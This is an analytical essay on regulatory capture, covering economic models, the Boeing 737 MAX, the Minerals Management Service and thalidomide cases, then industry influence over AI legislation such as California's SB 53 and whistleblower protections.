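*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) argues that a legislature lets its own agency favour an industry because the agency knows things the legislature does not. In a simple version of the model, Congress decides how much a company may charge without knowing its costs, which the agency sometimes discovers. Congress would cut the price if it learned that costs were low, so the company gains if the agency claims to have found nothing. The agency can hide evidence but cannot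 forge it, so the only favour it can sell the company is to withhold what it found.

Let *R* be the profit that the company keeps if the agency stays silent, and *k* the value to the regulator of each dollar the company could spend on winning that silence. A hint about a future job is worth less to an official than the same amount in cash, so *k* is below 1. Congress can keep the regulator honest by paying a reward *w* for disclosure, provided that

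*w* ≥ *k* × *R*.

Suppose a company would lose $50 million (*R*) if an official reported the truth, and each dollar it spends on influencing the official is worth 10 cents to them (*k* = 0.1). The reward for reporting then has to be at least $5 million. Few governments would pay an official that much, but they can lower *k* by banning gifts and restricting later jobs, or they can lower *R*. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the best response is to reduce the industry's stake in the agency's decisions. Congress could, for example, reimburse more of the company's costs and let it keep less of any saving. The company would then lose less if the truth came out, but it would also have less reason to be efficient.

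In this model, the highest bidder for an agency's favour does not always win. A group that benefits when Congress stays uninformed has more power than one that benefits from disclosure, because the agency can help the first group by withholding what it knows. A safety regulator that learns of a defect can likewise help the manufacturer by not reporting it.

### Cultural capture

Some officials accept no favours and still adopt the industry's views. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted trainees in other platoons, even though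 the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the agency that regulated the bank.

A ban on gifts would not have changed that official's loyalties. Possible remedies include recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing someone inside the agency to argue the opposite case. But the evidence that cultural capture changes policy is weak. Experiments show that group loyalty affects how people treat each other, but they don't show that it decided any banking rule, and there were respectable economic arguments for the deregulation that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak himself completely conceded the problem of proving cultural capture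 in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016).

### Carpenter and Moss's test

Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a critic who looks for a winner and then calls the agency captured will nearly always succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should

- say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
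- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million a year to operate, for a net benefit of $60 million. If the industry's influence reduces that benefit by $30 million, the public is still better off with the rule, and capture is *weak*. If it reduces the benefit by $70 million, the rule does $10 million of net harm, and capture is *strong*. Abolishing the rule or replacing the agency would then be better than leaving things as they are. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare.

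Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. One decision often cited as a classic case is the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which scholars attributed to pressure from existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found no evidence of improper pressure. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

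The test may be too strict. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that the editors themselves admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. At a panel reported by The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro argued that an agency that frequently adopts rules favouring the industry at least invites an inference of capture. The strict standard makes sense for condemning an agency or abolishing its rules, but legislators do not need to prove that capture has already happened just to ban gifts to inspectors.

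### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

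Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a manufacturer set up a unit whose members check designs against the safety rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which items to review itself, and it tends to hand over more as a project advances. Boeing paid the salaries of the about 1,500 people in its unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

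MCAS began as a minor system that could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. At Boeing's request, those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system misfired, which the pilot judged catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency.

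Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as minor. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training.

After an 18-month inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's main themes. The conflict was that Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA to the company that paid them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who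 responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. Staff of the House transportation committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan" (Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). Earlier in 2020, a panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded that the system of delegation was sound overall. The charge of capture also fits poorly with Boeing's admission, in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company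 has little need to deceive a regulator that already does what it wants. Better evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and accepted Boeing's position on how well the MAX protected its rudder cables. The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, even though it estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault.

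Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and may not delegate the certification of certain critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. The act also stops the FAA from rewarding its own senior staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

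The FAA still delegates this work, partly because replacing delegation would be expensive. In 2019 the agency's acting head estimated that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing still pays the people who check its designs. An expert panel required by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of their unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

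### The Minerals Management Service

The FAA depended on Boeing for technical work, whereas the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had conflicting duties. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of their income and regulate safety on their rigs. By the late 2000s it was bringing in roughly $10 billion or more a year, which made it one of the government's largest sources of revenue other than taxes.

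Every safety measure that slowed drilling also delayed this income. If a well produces 20,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the government takes 18.75% (the rate for new leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 2008), the government earns

20,000 × $80 × 0.1875 = $300,000 a day.

A safety test that delays production by a week postpones $2.1 million of revenue. Officials could see that cost at once, while the benefit was a small reduction in the chance of a disaster.

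On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people and began an oil leak that lasted 87 days. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The federal offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had no rule that required the test or explained how to do it. MMS had been considering mandatory safety-management systems since the early 1990s, but the industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the standard stayed voluntary until after the spill. MMS had also accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico, among the wildlife to protect there.

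The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, ran a programme in Colorado that collected the government's royalties in oil instead of cash and sold the oil. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the programme's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. In May 2010 the inspector general's office reported that inspectors at an office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips, meals and tickets to a football game. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company, and found no violations.

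These reports are good evidence of corruption but poor evidence of what caused the spill. The Colorado staff sold oil and did not inspect rigs, the Louisiana findings concerned earlier years, and neither office supervised BP's well. Christopher Carrigan's study of MMS, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators also pushed it to favour industry by giving it goals that were hard to reconcile. Even inspectors who refused every gift would have worked for an agency with a lot of revenue to protect and few staff to inspect rigs. According to an Interior Department review, there was one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf and one for every five on the Pacific coast.

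The Interior Secretary announced the agency's division within a month of the explosion. A new office took over revenue in October 2010, and separate bureaus took over leasing and safety a year later. Inspectors also had to recuse themselves from inspecting companies that had recently employed them. The division removed the conflict of duties within one agency, though all three bodies still answered to the same secretary. But it did not by itself make the regulators competent. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Splitting a regulator can increase its dependence on industry if the parts end up with less expertise than the whole, a risk that Moss and Carpenter raise about complex industries in general.

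### Staff who move between regulator and industry

The Louisiana inspector who was negotiating for a job is an extreme example of the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. Such movement is common. Chicago Booth cites a watchdog's count that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, filed 789 notices in five years disclosing plans to represent companies before the agency. Such counts measure how often people move but not whether the prospect of moving changes their decisions.

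The best evidence that the prospect of a job in industry can influence regulators comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications, often for much higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office granted 63% of applications overall, but examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the application came from their future employer.

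An examiner might simply have joined a firm that filed good applications. But the office allocates applications almost at random within each technical speciality, and the researchers compared how the same examiner treated different firms. They also found three patterns that are hard to explain by quality:

- Examiners who later left were more generous to other firms near their future employer, where they might also have hoped to work.
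- The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring.
- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign that they were weaker.

None of this proves that there was a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures. The study is therefore stronger evidence of biased decisions than of the intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

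At the SEC, the effect seems to go the other way. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that law firms which defend companies against the agency tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. SEC lawyers who want these jobs can improve their chances by winning difficult cases, and the public benefits from the extra effort. The SEC may differ from the patent office because employers can see a lawyer's skill in a courtroom victory, while a rejected application mainly annoys the firm that filed it. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that research on bank examiners has also tended not to find capture. A literature review described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that how desirable such moves are can vary by agency.

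A complete ban on later employment in the industry would end the temptation but could deter skilled people from joining the regulator. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not on their own justify even a *cooling-off period*, a fixed time when former officials may not take certain jobs. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that a conditional restriction can deter capture while keeping most of the job's appeal. A regulator could start with the narrowest case by barring officials from deciding matters that involve a company with which they are discussing a job.

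### Thalidomide and the US drug regulator

In September 1960 the Merrell company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. The law then allowed a company to start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete. Each time, Merrell had to submit it again and the 60 days started over.

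Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. After she read a British report of nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, she asked for more evidence, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them caused by tablets that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials.

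Kelsey's integrity and training were important, but she also had the legal power to delay approval until Merrell supplied adequate evidence that thalidomide was safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, which nobody could have done in 1960. Without that power, an equally determined official could only have written a warning. Luck helped too, since the news from Germany arrived before Kelsey ran out of grounds for delay.

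Kelsey's case shows that one part of an agency can resist industry pressure while another gives in to it. The year she arrived, the head of the agency's antibiotics division resigned after a Senate inquiry revealed that he had earned $287,000 from medical journals that depended on money from drug companies.

Congress strengthened the FDA's position in 1962 by requiring companies to wait for the agency's approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The publicity also gave the FDA a reputation it wanted to keep. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison in which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar attributes the relative independence of three US health agencies, including the FDA, partly to their own scientific expertise, which gave them legitimacy and made them harder to pressure.

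This protection has drawbacks and limits. An agency that fears another thalidomide may delay useful medicines, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs. The FDA also hasn't always kept its distance from companies. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its 11 outside advisers had found the evidence of effectiveness adequate. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely its staff had worked with the manufacturer.

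### Conditions that recur

The two safety regulators that failed, the FAA and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), knew too little without the industry's help. The FAA learned about the MCAS flight-control software from Boeing, and MMS relied heavily on the industry's own technical standards. An honest official in that position may approve something dangerous because nobody has mentioned the danger. Expertise inside the agency helps, as it did at the FDA, but the FDA's Frances Kelsey also had the power to refuse approval until the company produced evidence of safety.

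A regulator with a stake in the industry's success is also at risk of capture, and changing its formal duties may not be enough to remove that stake. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, more than twenty years before the MAX crashes. The agency's managers still remained sensitive to Boeing's schedules, so the 2020 act addressed how the FAA rewarded them.

Individual officials often had more to lose by objecting than by agreeing. A Boeing employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf and held one up risked trouble with the company that set their pay, and a patent examiner who rejected an application risked annoying a future employer. An official who approved something weak usually faced no consequences, at least until a disaster. Publicity can change this, but it tends to come late. According to research summarised by Moss and Carpenter, US mine inspectors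 enforce the rules more aggressively after well-publicised accidents.

These conditions are warning signs, but they cannot reliably predict capture. Investigators study agencies closely after people have died, so nobody knows how many regulators with the same weaknesses have resisted capture. The cases are more useful for choosing a remedy. The FAA did not know how far MCAS could move the tail, and a ban on gifts would not have fixed that. MMS had an interest in revenue, which better engineers would not have removed. The rule that spared Kelsey from having to prove harm helps with both problems, because it gives the company a reason to disclose evidence and lets an official refuse approval simply because evidence is missing.

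## Industry influence over AI rules

AI regulators depend on the industry for technical knowledge, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. This makes regulatory capture a reasonable worry but does not show that it has happened. Much of the relevant activity happens in private meetings, so researchers have tried to study it indirectly.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about US policy from January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Each looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

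| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which questions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and take part in policymaking directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers and think tanks, who advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
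| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Much of the public debate, by contrast, was about large companies using strict rules to keep competitors out. Some interviewees cited attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute threshold. But most did not think US policy had been captured, and the researchers warned against concluding that it had.

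The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Two interviewees who had read the same article about lobbying would add two to the count. The researchers recruited interviewees partly by convenience and referral. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so nobody from those companies could dispute the answers. Still, interviews can uncover private conversations that leave no public record.

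### What 100 news articles contained

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape the public debate, and violations or contentious interpretations of laws such as those on copyright and privacy. According to the abstract, the usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it conflicts with the national interest.

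The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but how often each tactic appears in it partly reflects what journalists cover. Reporters at a summit hear many speeches and few private negotiations, so public arguments will seem common and quiet requests for an exemption will seem rare. The coding also can't show whether an argument changed a rule or whether it was wrong. A minister who repeats the claim that a rule would stifle innovation may be right or may have been misled by a company.

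Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than most of Wei's interviewees reached. The later study covers a longer period, but it also counts attempts at influence that may have failed. Neither study meets Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly moved a particular policy away from the public interest.

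### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million, though that total covers many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger. Two new *super PACs* appeared in August 2025. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta started one for California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes both as aiming to discourage AI regulation. Leading the Future said it had raised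 $125 million by the end of 2025, and Meta had put about $65 million into its state committees by February 2026. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Most of the campaign for the November midterms was still to come, so the final totals are probably higher.

Spending shows how much a group cares about an outcome, but not whether the money affected it. A group may spend heavily because it is losing, and donations may go to a politician who already opposes regulation and would have voted the same way without them.

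### The audit clause that disappeared from SB 53

California publishes each version of a bill and the analyses that staff write before votes, so readers can trace the history of a single clause, which can reveal more than a spending total. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a yearly independent audit to SB 53. Auditors would have checked whether large developers followed their own safety protocols and sent the results to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 16 July, explains that the duty would begin only in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

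The audit clause was still in the bill on 20 August, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) described its "reporting and auditing requirements". The committee removed it on 29 August. While reading out decisions on 261 bills, the chair, Buffy Wicks, announced that SB 53 would pass without the audit and with the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), contains no explanation or discussion. Wicks attributed the changes in some other bills to their authors but did not do so here, so this change probably came from the committee rather than from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

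The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI was not listed as an opponent, but on 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would probably have exempted OpenAI from the audit too. Transformer reported that companies were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

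The best evidence that industry pressure removed the audit is the privacy committee's September analysis, which lists the audit's removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". But the analysis does not name the opponent or the concern. The trade groups' letter in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) objects to the penalties, the whistleblower rules and the exemption for smaller companies. It does not mention audits, but the audit had already been removed by then.

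The state's budget problems and the shortage of auditors are weaker explanations. Wicks opened the hearing by describing the budget problems, but developers would have hired the auditors, so the state would have saved little. The shortage was a real problem, but the 2030 start date already allowed for it. According to the committee's 2026 analysis of SB 813, two other 2025 AI bills, on chatbots and health care, also lost audit clauses. This suggests opposition to AI audits in general, not only to this one.

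In September, the bill also lost its whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update which developers it covered. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told a hearing that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). He was describing changes made after the audit was removed, so his account does not show who wanted it removed. The industry probably helped remove the audit, but the public record does not show which company or group did so, or how.

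### A small pool of experts

Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, and many of them move between the organisations that make the rules and those that must follow them. Ziosi and colleagues disclosed such moves in their November 2026 Carnegie report on how California should implement SB 53. Of its 13 writers and five advisers, six had changed jobs since doing the work:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic. He had been one of the three leaders of the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53.
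- Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI. He had earlier advised the White House on AI.
- Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use.
- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins went to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.
- Marta Ziosi went to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

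These moves do not show that anyone slanted the report's advice. Chen's move gave the state expertise it needs, and barring such people from government would make officials more dependent on the companies. But the study of patent examiners in the previous section found that people can favour a future employer before they join it. The writers deserve credit for disclosing as much as they did, but readers could judge that risk better if disclosures also gave the date on which each person began discussing the new job.

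### Why AI companies supported audits

In 2026 Illinois adopted a yearly audit requirement like the one California had dropped, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. In California, TechNet opposed SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The July analysis doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic as supporting or opposing that bill, but it quotes an Anthropic proposal that goes further than either state's law.

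One explanation is that the companies accept real oversight. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of danger and for government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and publish their opinion of the redactions. These rules could seriously hurt Anthropic's business. A careful company may also want a law that binds its competitors. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that without such a law, developers might have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

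The less flattering explanation is that audits help large incumbents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A developer that already works with outside evaluators would pay less for an audit than a rival that does not, and could help write the standard both must meet. A mild audit requirement might also prevent a stricter one. The Illinois requirement is mild because it lets the developer choose its auditor and write the framework that the auditor checks.

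However, the $500 million threshold exempts most start-ups, so these laws are a poor way to keep new competitors out. In California, the trade associations objected to exempting smaller developers. They may have sincerely believed that small companies can build dangerous models, as the governor's working group had warned, or they may have hoped that a broader bill would draw more opposition.

Trade associations also speak for many companies whose interests differ. California's SB 813 concerned AI systems of all kinds, and TechNet complained that states were creating conflicting standards, so a frontier developer could support the Illinois audit and dislike SB 813 without contradicting itself. An association can object on behalf of members who would rather stay quiet. At the September 2025 hearing on SB 53, Assembly member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener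 replied that he couldn't speak for them, though Anthropic's representative had come to support the bill.

OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It asked for an exemption from California's rules less than a year before it supported the Illinois audit, and Brockman helped fund a campaign against regulation, though his donations are not company policy. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who later led the paper on AI Assurance Levels, suspected that OpenAI just wanted fewer bills. OpenAI may have changed its mind since, or concluded that some audit was inevitable and the Illinois one was acceptable.

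Future decisions could help to separate the two explanations:

| Decision | A company that accepts oversight would probably | A company that seeks an advantage would probably |
|---|---|---|
| The state proposes to assign auditors at random | Support the idea or suggest practical changes | Insist on choosing its own |
| Officials write the audit standard | Accept tests that its own models might fail | Favour tests that it passes and its rivals do not |
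| Legislators consider covering smaller developers | Ask how dangerous their models are | Support it if compliance would be hard for them |
| An auditor reports a serious fault | Fix it, even if that delays a release | Attack the report or change auditors |

A company could have both motives. Legislators do not need to determine a company's motives before passing an audit law, because a good audit exposes dangers whatever its supporters wanted. But they should expect a company that wants only an advantage to oppose the details that make an audit hard to game.

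### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymaking for civil society. Expertise is probably the most urgent, because officials who cannot assess a company's claims have to rely on someone else's judgment. California's Department of Justice estimated that an early version of SB 53 would require eight staff and about $2 million a year (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The posts were for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and secretaries, not for people who train or test frontier models. Governments could pay people with that experience above the normal scale or borrow them from universities for a year or two.

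The field is so small that a cooling-off period covering all industry jobs could leave the regulator without applicants. A narrower rule could bar officials for one year from joining any developer whose reports they had handled.

Public records of lobbying contacts would have resolved many of the questions about SB 53. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it paid, but not which clause it wanted to remove. Legislators could publish a log of each meeting, listing the date, the people present, the clause discussed and any wording the visitors proposed. Some lobbying would move to informal conversations, and the log would need an exception for whistleblowers. Nor would the log make the meetings more balanced, since public-interest groups can afford fewer lobbyists.

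Reserved seats can improve the balance where officials write technical standards. The July 2026 draft of SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission with two seats for AI businesses and one each for an academic, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the attorney general. Encode objected that the governor would appoint most of the members, and the bill's author agreed to give two of the appointments to the legislature. The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, whereas established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts. That is a fair point, but large companies can send staff to years of meetings more easily than charities can. Specialist working groups could draft the standards and leave the final vote to a balanced commission. The law Newsom signed gives the work to a state agency, which could still set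 up such groups.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for public-interest groups, which they called *tripartism*. A group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to bring a case. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If it had a 30% chance of winning over each, independently, it would have a 9% chance of winning over both. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too close to the industry could lose it.

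In AI, the chances of industry influencing a regulator and an advocacy group are unlikely to be independent, because both hire from the same small pool and many of the groups share funders. Groups can also have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care and many others, who may also press a central regulator to protect them. Even so, a group with access to confidential files could have checked whether OpenAI assigned the missing risk tiers, which the Midas Project could not do from public documents. The group's members would have to protect trade secrets as strictly as officials do.

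The EU has created a more limited outside check, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the European Commission a *qualified alert* about a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. The experts can therefore formally raise a danger that officials have missed or prefer to ignore, but the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Requiring the Commission to publish each alert and its reply, with trade secrets removed, would prevent it from quietly ignoring one.

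## Whistleblowers and incident reports

An expert panel can only warn about dangers it has heard of, and when a company games an accountability mechanism, its public record often contains nothing false. If a developer publishes only the mildest of 27 test results, the published number is correct, and an auditor who asks for the report behind it gets a genuine one. Only the engineers who ran the other 26 tests know what is missing. Boeing employees likewise knew of the alarming simulator result that the FAA never saw.

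Whistleblower laws protect, and sometimes pay, people who pass on such facts. Incident-reporting laws oblige the company itself to report certain events.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The researchers searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it.

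| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's own industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more than twice as many frauds as the SEC, the financial markets regulator responsible for finding them. Employees' real share may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst. The table omits frauds that were never exposed, and their effect on these results is unknown.

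Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for other industry features, though health care may be unusual in ways they could not measure. They found no effect from the protection against retaliation that Congress introduced in 2002, but their data ended only two years later.

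### The SEC's rewards

In 2010 Congress created a similar programme for breaches of securities law. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion by autumn 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Annual payments fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to $60 million in 2025, then rose to $158 million in 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

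The SEC's whistleblower programme appears to deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who estimate that it made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely. The programme also attracts many useless tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people.

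Casey and Niblett argue that people with weak evidence should have something to lose. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can bring a lawsuit on the government's behalf and bears costs if it fails. Suppose winning would bring $3 million and losing would cost $1 million. A person whose chance of winning is *q* gains on average only if

3*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 0.25,

so people with weaker cases stay away. A tip to the SEC costs almost nothing to send.

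In frontier AI, too few reports seem a bigger danger than too many, because researchers who speak up already risk their careers and perhaps valuable shares. A reward set as a share of penalties would do little to offset that risk, since even 30% of California's $1 million maximum penalty is only $300,000. A state that wanted to pay AI whistleblowers would need larger penalties or a separate fund.

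### Whom California protects

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this list with "covered employees". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could cover a small safety team or, read broadly, everyone who works on information security.

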